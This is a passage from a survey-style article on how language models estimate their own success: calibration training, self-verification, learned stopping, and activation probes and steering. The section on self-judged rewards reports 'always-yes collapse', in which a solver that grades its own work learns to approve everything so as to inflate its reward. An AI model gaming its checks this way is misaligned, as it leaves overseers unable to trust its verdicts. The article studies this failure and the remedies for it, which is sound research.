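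The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model in two separate runs. One run used HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, and the researchers sometimes removed the relevant paragraphs. The other used mathematics problems. In the table, *calibration error* is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and *discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

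| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Mathematics: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Same solver, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

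On HotpotQA, the solver rewarded only for right answers had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a solver that always claims 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time. Its discrimination was 0.50, which is no better than chance. Outcome training had made it much better at answering, but its stated confidence carried almost no information. RLCR fixed most of this problem and lost less than one point of accuracy.

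The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that reads the problem and the solution and predicts whether the solution is right. RLCR did slightly better without it on HotpotQA, but in mathematics the classifier was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues matched its score of 0.78 by first fine-tuning their model on uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, but accuracy on unrelated subjects then fell to 43.8%, from 50.9% with plain RLCR.

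The solver's confidence depends only partly on the written analysis. When the researchers told the HotpotQA-trained solver to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of the solver trained only on right answers. Asking that second solver to write such an analysis lowered its error only to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and the solver trained with it could give a usable estimate without writing out any reasoning about its uncertainty.

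It is harder to tell whether this estimate is a self-model. It meets one condition, because it affects what the solver writes. But on HotpotQA almost any solver would fail if a paragraph were missing, so a good estimate there may mostly reflect the question. The classifier's success also suggests that much of the relevant information is in the problem and solution, which another model can read. To test this, researchers could check whether the stated confidence predicts this solver's failures better than it predicts those of other solvers with similar accuracy.

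The estimate also transfers imperfectly. On six other sets of questions, the HotpotQA-trained solver had a calibration error of 0.21, about half that of the original model but still large. When it gave several contradictory answers to the same question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 1. RLCR also doesn't teach the solver to use its estimate to decide whether to try again, since the solver states its confidence only after it has given its answer. Outside software can use the estimate, and weighting votes by it improved accuracy.

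### When the solver's verdicts set its reward

All of these methods use an answer key or a separate model to check whether the solver's judgment was right. *Soft-SVeRL* describes what happened without this outside check.

The solver, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, was trained to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". Another model turned each instruction into a checklist, and the solver judged its own response against each item. Its reward depended on how many items it approved. On IFEval, a test of 541 prompts that a program can grade exactly, the solver's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 updates. The solver came to approve almost everything, which the researchers call *always-yes collapse*.

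*Soft-SVeRL* attributes the collapse partly to shared biases. The responses a solver is most likely to write are also the ones it is most likely to misjudge. If it miscounts bullet points while writing, it may miscount them in the same way while checking.

The other cause is a shared objective. Suppose the solver meets 60% of the requirements, and as a judge it approves 95% of the requirements it has met and 30% of those it hasn't. Its average reward is 0.69. Learning to meet 70% of the requirements would raise this to about 0.76, while learning to approve everything would raise it to 1. With a separate, fixed verifier, only better responses can increase the reward. When the same weights do both jobs, training can also increase it by making the judge more lenient. Once the judge approves everything, every attempt earns the same reward, so the reward can no longer train the solver to improve.

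Another experiment in the paper helps separate these causes. The researchers used the original solver as a fixed verifier, which keeps many of the shared biases but removes the shared objective. After 200 updates, the trained solver scored 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. Shared biases may be enough to prevent improvement, while the steep fall seems to require the shared objective. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in length.

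Judges trained on external labels can also drift toward approval. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to accept or reject proofs. Early in training, the models tended to accept, and their acceptances were much shorter than their rejections, which had to locate an error. GRPO's usual formula divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length, so a short, correct acceptance gets a larger update per token than a long, correct rejection. Yang and colleagues changed this weighting and gave no reward for garbled reasoning. Their largest model's accuracy then rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

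*Soft-SVeRL* addresses both causes of collapse. To counter shared biases, the researchers also trained the solver to judge examples with known labels. They later added the solver's own recent responses when repeated votes on them were lopsided enough to serve as labels. To counter the shared objective, they penalized "yes" votes on selected items in responses that had failed the checklist overall. They also had the solver vote several times on each item to reduce noise. The table gives IFEval scores after 100 updates.

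| Training setup | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Original solver | 73.89% |
| Known labels, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Same, with a weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| Same, adding the solver's recent responses | 76.27% |
| Same, with eight votes | 77.02% |

Each step is small, equivalent to about four or five of the 541 prompts, but together the remedies turned a large loss into a gain of about three points. A separate 20-billion-parameter verifier raised the score to 82.4% after 200 updates and 84.2% after 500, though part of that difference comes from longer training and a larger judge. The remedies remove the need to run a separate verifier during training, but they still depend on examples with known labels from outside the solver.

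*DeepSeekMath-V2* avoids the shared objective because the model that grades the solver has separate weights. The solver and verifier could still share biases, because each is built from earlier versions of the other and related models supplied all the new labels in the last two iterations. The experts who graded the contest proofs provided a check that didn't depend on these models.

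## How a solver learns when to stop

Solvers trained with RLCR state their confidence only after they have answered. To replace the controller, a solver has to decide whether to continue while it is still reasoning. Several training methods make solvers stop earlier, but some require very little judgment from the solver.

### What another thousand tokens is worth

A simple stopping rule is to keep working while the next step's expected gain in success is large enough to justify the extra computation. Suppose a solver gets 50% of problems right if it stops after 1,000 tokens, 68% after 2,000, 75% after 3,000 and 77% after 4,000. The second thousand tokens add 18 points, the third 7 and the fourth 2. If developers think another thousand tokens are justified only by a gain of more than 5 points, the solver should stop at 3,000. If they require more than 10 points, it should stop at 2,000.

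Looking one step ahead works only if the gains keep shrinking. On a problem with a long calculation, the chance of success might be 10% after 1,000 tokens, still 10% after 2,000, and 60% after 3,000. The one-step rule would stop at 1,000, although at the lower penalty per token, another 2,000 tokens would gain 50 percentage points for a penalty of 10. A better rule compares stopping now with stopping at any later point.

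The figures in the first example are averages, and a solver can do better by treating different problems differently. Suppose it solves half the problems in the first thousand tokens, another 18% in the second thousand, 7% in the third and 2% in the fourth, and never solves the remaining 23%. The table shows the value of different kinds of information at the lower price.

| What the solver can recognize | Problems solved | Average tokens | Accuracy minus price |
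|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it always stops at 3,000 | 75% | 3,000 | 60.0 |
| When it has the right answer | 77% | 2,070 | 66.7 |
| Also, after 1,000 tokens, which problems it will never solve | 77% | 1,380 | 70.1 |

The first row is a blanket policy. The others require an estimate of success or a proxy for one, such as whether the answer has stopped changing. The last row also requires the solver to give up on hopeless problems, so knowing whether its current answer is right isn't enough.

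In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tested this difference with a small classifier outside the solver that decided when to interrupt its reasoning. They trained one version to predict whether the solver's current answer was right, and another to predict whether stopping was safe, either because the current answer was right or because the solver would get the problem wrong anyway. On mathematics problems with two Qwen3 models, the second version saved a larger share of tokens than the first, by 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points, under the same limit on lost answers.

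### How much reasoning solvers waste

Dong and colleagues also give an example of *overthinking*, meaning reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. They told Qwen3-32B that two people's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asked how old the older one will be in ten years. The solver reasoned for 1,060 tokens. When the researchers interrupted it at various points and asked for an answer, it first gave 99, the older person's present age, then 112 and 119. From 512 tokens on, it gave the right answer, 109, so it spent the second half of its reasoning confirming an answer it already had.

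Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, measured this on MATH500. They cut off the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter solver trained on R1's outputs, added a line saying it had enough information, and had it answer. With the first three quarters of its reasoning, the solver kept over 90% of its right answers. With half, it kept about three quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. Some wrong answers became right.

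Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, examined correct responses from three solvers and looked for the first step at which the right answer appeared. In most of these responses, the solver wrote more steps after that one. In one response, it reached the answer in 500 tokens and wrote another 452.

These measurements probably overstate how much a solver could save. A solver can't choose to stop three quarters of the way through its reasoning, because it doesn't know the full length in advance. Saving half the tokens also isn't worth losing a quarter of the right answers unless tokens are expensive. And Huang and colleagues counted only responses that ended correctly. The solver may need a check to correct a wrong answer, even if the same check looks wasteful after a right one.

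Huang and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding about problems from that year's AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. For 72% of the problems with both right and wrong attempts, the longer attempts were more likely to be wrong. This doesn't show that extra reasoning caused the errors, since a solver may reason for longer when it is trying to fix an attempt that is already going badly.

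Some problems do need the time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Dong and colleagues found that for one in ten of the questions their Qwen3 solvers eventually got right, the solvers settled on the right answer only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broader set of academic questions, the figure was about 2,000 to 3,100. A solver that learned to stop early on easier questions would lose many of these answers.

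### What a token limit teaches

The most direct way to train a solver to stop is to give it no reward for a late answer. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained three existing solvers with GRPO, stated a token limit in the prompt, and cut off every attempt at that limit before scoring it. A right answer within the limit earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0.

Starting with a very tight limit could make most attempts fail, so in one version the researchers lowered the limit in rounds, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. They saved copies of the solver during each round and continued with the one that wrote the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on older competition problems. The table shows averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

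| Solver | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8% | 57.4% | 10,355 | 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7% | 63.2% | 5,914 | 3,370 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 82.4% | 8,763 | 4,494 |

The first solver had learned only by imitating R1's outputs, so reinforcement learning could still make it more accurate while shortening its own outputs. The other two had already been through reinforcement learning, and both lost accuracy. QwQ-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 78.8% to 72.5%.

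Under a hard token limit, a right answer within the limit earns the same reward after 500 tokens as after 1,900, and tokens beyond the limit are useless. Training still shortens the answers because their lengths vary between attempts, so a solver that typically finishes just under the limit will often overrun it.

The researchers allowed up to 32,768 tokens during testing. The smallest solver, last trained with a limit of 2,000, averaged 1,938 tokens on MATH-500 and 5,631 on the harder AIME. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that it can still reason at length when a problem requires it. But the original solver also wrote almost three times as much on the AIME as on MATH-500, and training shortened its answers by 64% to 70% on all four test sets. The same pattern would appear if the solver had only learned to write more tersely. In one example, the trained solver restated a problem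 in 166 tokens, where it had previously used 453. Averages can hide changes on individual problems, but these figures don't show that the solver became better at judging when to stop.

### Leaving late answers out of training

When late answers are scored as wrong, GRPO penalizes every sound step in an attempt that hits the length limit just before reaching a right answer. To avoid this, *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, can leave cut-off attempts out of the update, which researchers call *overlong filtering*. It also offers a softer penalty that grows with the length of the overrun.

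Filtering out unfinished attempts can remove the pressure to finish. Suppose a short method always finishes within the limit and is right 60% of the time. A longer method finishes only half the time, but is right in 80% of the attempts that finish. The short method solves 60% of problems and the longer one 40%, but training that ignores unfinished attempts favors the longer method because 80% of its remaining attempts are right.

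Several teams found that answers grew longer with filtering. In *UloRL* (2025), output length grew so fast that the researchers went back to scoring late answers as wrong. *VL Norm* (2025) compared the options on the Countdown number puzzle and found that filtering produced the longest answers and the softer penalty the shortest, but neither improved performance.

Whether filtering helps may depend on how tight the token limit is. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), filtering improved an early stage of training with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. In the last stage, with a limit of about 32,000, training without it gave shorter and better answers. This is probably because a tight limit cuts off many sound attempts, while attempts that reach a generous limit have more often gone wrong.

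*EasyPPO* (2026) found a more serious failure in PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward an attempt will earn, and updates the solver by comparing the actual reward with this prediction. When the researchers excluded cut-off attempts from the training of both networks, the share of attempts that reached the length limit rose toward 100%. The critic had learned only how well attempts do if they finish, so its predictions did not account for the risk of not finishing. Training was most stable when the critic learned from every attempt and the solver learned only from those that finished.

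### Stopping at a requested length

A controller can also give the solver a target and train it to comply. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a line such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, with targets chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in their first version, L1-Exact, was

*c* − 0.0003 × |target − length|

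Missing the target by 1,000 tokens carries a penalty of 0.3, equivalent to 30 points of accuracy in the stopping rule. In the earlier example, a solver told to use 2,000 tokens could gain 7 points by continuing to 3,000 but would lose 30. If it found the answer after 1,000 tokens, it would lose 30 points by stopping there. It therefore does best to stop at the target, regardless of its confidence in its answer.

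To do this, the solver has to track how much it has written. That counts as a small self-model, although the solver learns nothing about its abilities from it.

The second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. A right answer earns 0.5 if its length is exactly the maximum, more the further it stays under, up to 1, and gradually less if it goes over. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. This version therefore rewards the solver for stopping once it has the right answer, but not for giving up early on a problem it can't solve.

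L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics but off by 20% to 40% on other kinds of questions. L1-Max was as accurate as a version of the same solver trained without targets and often used as little as half the tokens of L1-Exact.

Aggarwal and Welleck also compared these solvers with S1, a controller that cuts off a solver's reasoning at the budget or inserts the word "Wait" if the solver stops too soon. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained solvers were 20 to 25 points more accurate. S1 often cuts off the reasoning halfway through, whereas a trained solver can choose a method that fits the budget.

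The South Korean company Naver also trained a commercial model with both of L1's rewards, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). Naver used the exact version for about 300 updates to teach length control, then the maximum version for about 100 to shorten the answers.

### From an outside search to a trained habit

An outside procedure can decide when to stop without giving the solver a target. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common design in which one component estimates, at certain checkpoints, whether the reasoning so far is enough for an answer. A stopping rule uses this estimate to decide whether to stop, and if so, the software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning. Some procedures base the estimate on the text or on a trial answer, and others on the solver's internal activity.

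Huang and colleagues built *SAGE*, a procedure that compares several lines of reasoning instead of cutting one short. It scores each line by the average log-probability of its tokens, so text the solver is more likely to write scores higher. In the version used for training, SAGE keeps two lines at a time. The solver writes four possible next steps for each, and SAGE keeps the two highest-scoring of the eight resulting lines. When a step ends with the solver's own end-of-thinking marker, SAGE accepts that line as complete. Once it has accepted two lines, the search stops and the solver writes an answer for each.

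The researchers tested a wider version on 100 problems from MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter solver. Ordinary sampling got 84% right using an average of 3,419 tokens, and SAGE got 92% right using 2,655. A similar search that ranked lines only by the probability of their latest token used 2,129 tokens but got 79% right. Stopping early was therefore not enough to improve accuracy. Ranking lines by the average probability of all their tokens seems to have helped SAGE identify good reasoning.

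Huang and colleagues conclude that solvers "implicitly know the appropriate time to stop thinking", but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. SAGE has the solver write many continuations and selects among them, so part of the improvement may come from selection, as in best-of-n. A high average probability could also reflect a familiar kind of problem or a fluent style. The solver's probabilities clearly contain information useful for stopping, but the solver needed an outside search to use it.

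*SAGE-RL* trains the solver to do without that search. For each problem, SAGE supplies two of the eight attempts in a GRPO group, and the solver samples the other six normally. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, with no length penalty. SAGE's attempts are shorter and more often correct, so the update makes the solver more likely to take the same steps and stop at the same points. After training, the solver answers in a single attempt without the search.

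On their project page, Huang and colleagues report that SAGE-RL used 44.1% fewer tokens and was 2.1 points more accurate "compared to state-of-the-art baselines". Their detailed results, however, show savings of that size when they compare SAGE-RL with the original solvers. Plain GRPO also shortened the answers, probably because the training runs limited output to about 8,200 tokens. The table gives averages calculated from their published results on four sets of mathematics problems.

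| Solver | Original | Plain GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.7%, 9,451 tokens | 42.6%, 6,815 tokens | 44.3%, 5,672 tokens |
| DeepScaleR | 44.7%, 7,114 | 46.7%, 6,426 | 47.2%, 5,951 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1%, 8,889 | 56.0%, 6,816 | 57.0%, 4,895 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4%, 12,902 | 69.5%, 9,134 | 70.1%, 7,004 |

Adding SAGE to plain GRPO cut token use by 7% to 28% and raised accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.7 points. That is a useful gain, given that SAGE changes only two of every eight attempts. For the smallest solver, it lengthened training only from 27.1 to 30.2 hours. Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the four solvers, ended slightly less accurate than it began.

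The trained solvers also stopped sooner after reaching a right answer, which is the best evidence that they learned to do some of SAGE's work as a controller. But this measure again left out responses that ended in a wrong answer, so a solver that had stopped checking its answers would also score well. As in ThinkPrune, responses shortened by similar proportions on easy and hard problems. The 7-billion-parameter solver's responses became 43% to 48% shorter on all four sets.

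A stronger test is to train another solver with stopping points chosen without regard to the reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) ran this test on PUMA, a procedure that stops when new steps repeat earlier ones and the answer has settled. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter solver on reasoning cut where PUMA would have stopped made it 12.8 points more accurate than fine-tuning on reasoning cut at fixed positions. With reinforcement learning, the advantage was 3.8 points at a similar saving in tokens. The solver therefore benefited from where PUMA stopped, not just from shorter examples.

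### Giving the solver short attempts to learn from

Reinforcement learning can reinforce early stopping only if the solver sometimes stops early. When Han and colleagues sampled 500 answers to one problem from a 7-billion-parameter solver, almost none were shorter than 1,000 tokens. Their method, *Just-Enough Thinking*, creates short attempts from long ones. The solver writes complete attempts, and software cuts them at a series of points, adds the line about having enough information, and has the solver answer. Training uses both the complete and the shortened attempts.

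Every right answer earns an extra reward based on its length, highest for the shortest right answer in the group and lowest for the longest. Wrong answers earn no length reward, so, as with L1-Max, the solver has no incentive to give up quickly on problems it can't solve.

On a set of Olympiad problems, training raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter solver from 47.0% to 51.6% and shortened its answers by 46.3%, from 7,679 to 4,121 tokens. Plain reinforcement learning, without the cuts or the length reward, gave 46.6% accuracy and 5,822 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter solver gained less. Its average accuracy over five test sets rose from 74.5% to 75.2%. Plain reinforcement learning raised it to 76.0% but used about 14% more tokens.

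Unlike the solvers in ThinkPrune and SAGE-RL, the smaller solver didn't shorten its answers everywhere. Its answers to the grade-school problems of GSM8K grew from 468 to 605 tokens, and accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.8%. The solver may have learned to use its tokens where they help, but the plain version lengthened these answers even more, so this pattern can't be attributed to Just-Enough Thinking.

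The solver trains on text that includes the added line, so it can learn to write "I have enough information" itself and take over the controller's role. But it could learn to write the line at a typical point in the reasoning without estimating whether it has enough information.

### Trained stopping compared with a fixed budget

Most of these papers compare a solver that stops early with one that reasons to the end. Dong and colleagues argue that an outside stopping rule should be compared with a fixed token budget, the simplest blanket policy. They tested their classifier and fixed budgets on 15 combinations of solver and task, requiring each to lose no more than 5% of questions. A question counted as lost if the solver would have got it right with its full reasoning but got it wrong by stopping early.

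The classifier saved 22.7% of the tokens on average, and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. Savings varied widely between tasks. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, the classifier saved 50.6% and the budget 33.6%. On MMLU-Pro, the classifier saved 19.2% and the budget 33.4%. Much of the budget's saving on MMLU-Pro came from questions the solver would have got wrong anyway, where cutting the reasoning short doesn't lower accuracy. Training methods that reward brevity only in correct answers don't directly reward this saving.

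Dong and colleagues also compared outside stopping rules with *AdaptThink*, a solver trained by reinforcement learning to skip its reasoning on easy questions. They applied the rules to the 7-billion-parameter solver from which other researchers had trained AdaptThink.

| Task | Tokens AdaptThink saved | Questions AdaptThink lost | Tokens the better outside rule saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.4% | 4.5% | 19.6% |
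| MATH-500 | 56.3% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.6% | 9.5% | 28.5% |

On mathematics, the trained solver saved about twice as much as the outside rules and was at least as accurate as the original. Training can change how the solver reasons, while an outside rule can only cut the reasoning short. On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink saved less and lost almost twice as many questions as the outside rules were allowed to.

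Outside rules also fail when the task changes. Dong and colleagues set each rule for one task and used it on another with the same solver. The classifier and the fixed budget each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. With Qwen3-8B, a classifier set on GSM8K lost 21.6% of the questions on MATH-500. But resetting the rules on questions from the new task brought the average loss back below 5% in every case. For the classifier, this required only a new threshold, and as few as 59 labeled questions can be enough to certify one. A solver trained to stop early may need further training.

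### Who decides in commercial models

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a separate module called a *router* handled part of the decision about when to stop. It sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned at length. OpenAI said at launch that it planned to combine these abilities in a single model.

Anthropic has moved more of the decision about how much to think into its Claude models. Older versions let developers set a thinking budget in tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, part of its developer documentation as of September 2026, says that newer versions have no such setting and that Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much, based on the request's complexity. The decision could rely mostly on information about problems, and the page doesn't explain how Anthropic trained the models to make it.

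Developers can still influence the decision from outside with an *effort* setting, which has up to five levels depending on the model. At the lowest level, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and at the highest it always thinks, with no limit on depth. The software writes the chosen level into the prompt as text, much like the targets in L1, but the setting doesn't guarantee a specific number of tokens.

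The hard limit on length remains outside the model. Developers set a maximum number of tokens for each request, covering both the thinking and the answer, and the software stops Claude at that number even if it hasn't finished. If this happens often, Anthropic advises developers to raise the maximum or lower the effort level.

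## Evidence inside the network of estimated success

A solver that learns to stop early may have an estimate of its own success, or it may only have learned how long its answers usually are. Its output often looks the same either way, so researchers can learn more by examining the numbers the network computes while it works.

### Reading and changing activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, typically a few thousand, for every token it processes. These numbers are called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from them. To build a probe for correctness, researchers save the activations from just after the solver writes each answer, label each answer right or wrong, and fit the classifier to the labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

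If a probe predicts correctness on new problems, the activations contain information about correctness, but the solver may not use it. To find out, researchers can change the activations while the solver runs, a technique called *steering*. They often average the activations in each of two contrasting situations, such as high and low confidence, and subtract the second average from the first to get a *direction*. If the solver uses this information, adding the direction should make it act more confidently, and subtracting it should make it act less confidently.

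A success estimate is part of a self-model only if it affects what the solver does, so steering is a more relevant test than probing. Most of the evidence still comes from probes.

### A probe that decides when to stop

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to six open solvers in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. Five had learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs, and the sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning. These solvers often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again, so one attempt can contain several answers. The researchers split the reasoning at such words and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each stretch and compare it with the key. The probe was trained to predict whether that answer was correct from the last layer's activations at the end of the stretch. Many of the best probes were linear.

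The table gives the discrimination of probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama solver, where 0.5 is chance. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes carried over fairly well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on mathematics were much weaker on logic. Calibration carried over less well. When the researchers trained and tested a probe on the same kind of problem, its calibration error was usually below 0.10 and never above 0.14. A probe trained on GSM8K had an error of 0.25 on the AIME, probably because 71% of the solver's GSM8K answers were right but only 35% of its AIME answers were.

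Some of the information appears before the answer does. On MATH, a probe predicted the coming answer's correctness with 65% accuracy a tenth of the way into a stretch and 79% at the end. But about 77% of the solver's answers on MATH were right, so a probe could come close to 79% accuracy by always predicting success.

The researchers then used the probe to decide when the same solver should stop on MATH. Stopping at the first answer that the probe rated more than 85% likely to be right cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 90% cut token use by 19% without changing accuracy. With a threshold of 80%, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% when the solver stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens.

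So the solver often kept reasoning after its activations indicated that it had the right answer. Cao and colleagues found much the same with the scores that models gave when asked.

### Problems the solver will fail

A controller would save more computation if it could recognize at the start which problems the solver will fail to solve. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on four solvers' activations at the last token of the question, before any reasoning. On 120 problems from four mathematics competitions, the classifiers predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether the solver would succeed.

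That figure overstates how well the method works. The test set was a fifth of the problems, or about 24, and some of the competitions are much harder than others. Classifiers given only the competition a problem came from were right 63% to 67% of the time, and those given features such as length and notation were right 56% to 72% of the time, so the activations contain more information than either. But when the researchers trained and tested within GSM8K alone, accuracy was 70% to 89%. It stayed higher, at 89% to 96%, within Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the solvers mostly fail.

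The solvers did not act on this information on their own. When the prompt invited them to admit that a problem was too hard, they never did so on the problems they failed. The researchers therefore used software to step in when the classifier predicted failure. The software began the solver's response with a statement that the problem was beyond its ability, and the solver continued with a short outline of an approach. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, this saved up to 93.6% of the tokens on problems the solver would have got wrong. Across all problems, it saved between 6% and 42%, depending on the solver.

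### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) changed the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to see how it would behave, which neither of the studies above did.

The researchers built their direction from a guessing game. The player rewrites a paragraph to satisfy a secret rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 for success or −1 for failure after each attempt. Once the player works out the rule, it gets every later paragraph right on the first try. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games in Qwen's style, which let the researchers choose when the discovery happened. They ran each game through Qwen and, in the first paragraph after the discovery, subtracted the average activations up to the dash from the average activations after it, when the player has just satisfied the rule. The average of this difference over all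 the games is the *value axis*.

On 25 held-out rules, the axis distinguished text after the rule was met from text before it, with a discrimination score above 0.95. Part of that score could reflect position, because the "after" text always comes later in the paragraph. The tests on other tasks are more informative.

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 AIME questions and then asked it whether its answer was correct. Activations just before the reply were further along the axis when Qwen was likely to say yes, with a discrimination above 0.75. Activations were also lower on the axis in attempts where Qwen backtracked, and they dropped sharply just before it wrote words such as "wait".

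Steering had matching effects. Pushing the activations up the axis made Qwen more likely to say that an unfinished attempt would succeed, and pushing them down made it less likely. The effect reversed when the researchers asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the axis does not simply promote the word "yes". Upward steering also reduced backtracking and downward steering increased it, so the quantity affects whether Qwen revises its work. On programming problems, upward steering produced shorter solutions with fewer comments.

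It is less clear that the axis estimates success. The AIME comparison used Qwen's stated belief, and the steering experiments measured how often Qwen backtracked, not whether backtracking helped. In another test, the researchers gave Qwen correct programs and damaged copies of them. The value on the axis fell most clearly for programs with shuffled lines, then for programs whose variables had all been renamed to single letters. Real bugs made less difference than renaming, even though renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working. This suggests that the axis partly tracks how ordinary the code looks.

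Training can also change a word's position on the axis for reasons unrelated to success. Jiang and colleagues used Direct Preference Optimization to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. Before training, the favored word ranked highest on the axis in 21% of trials, about the rate expected by chance. Afterwards it ranked highest in 36.2%. These models wrote fewer comments and less code when told to use the favored word in function and variable names, much as they did under upward steering, while other words had no such effect.

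A developer who reads confidence from this axis would therefore have to account for what training rewarded. If a verifier always accepts answers with an extra root, as in the earlier example, training on its verdicts could also raise the solver's internal confidence in those answers. None of these studies tested that case, but the word experiment makes it plausible.

### Confidence and declining to answer

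A solver could also use confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave several models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. They asked the same questions again with a fifth option that let the models decline to answer.

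GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round and declined to answer 56.6% in the second. Its chance of declining fell by about 12 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in its first-round confidence. The researchers measured this confidence before the model had the option to decline, so it can't simply be a record of the decision to decline.

To test whether confidence affects how often a model declines to answer, they steered Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined 28.2% of questions without steering. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Part of the effect's size comes from the method. The researchers built the steering direction by contrasting questions according to the gap between Gemma's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the direction may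 encode a tendency to decline as well as confidence in an answer.

Gemma's confidence also poorly predicted whether it was right. A probe on the activations just before the answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a discrimination of only 0.59. GPT-4o was right on 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer, not much above its 63.7% on all questions. Nelson and Narens observed that people's confidence can also guide their behavior without being accurate.

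### Agents that learned to pace

All of these models learned from human text, which is full of people expressing doubt, but small networks that play Sokoban learned without any such text. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes around a maze onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one early mistake can make a level unsolvable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a network with 1.29 million weights. It received a reward of −0.1 for every step, 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next, so it can keep working on a plan while the player moves.

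The trained agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, which left the board unchanged. This reduced its reward but gave the network more steps of computation. By the stopping rule from the previous section, six steps of pacing reduce the reward by 0.6, so they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of finishing by about 6 percentage points.

Several experiments support the idea that the agent paces in circles to gain time. The researchers fitted a probe to read which way the network planned to push each box. When they changed the activations to alter this plan, the agent's moves changed to match in about half the cases. At the start of a circle, the plan matched the agent's later actions less well than at comparable moments (a score of 51% against 68%), but it then improved faster than usual. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about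 three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found, over 1,000 episodes, that plans improved in every layer of the network during five forced pauses.

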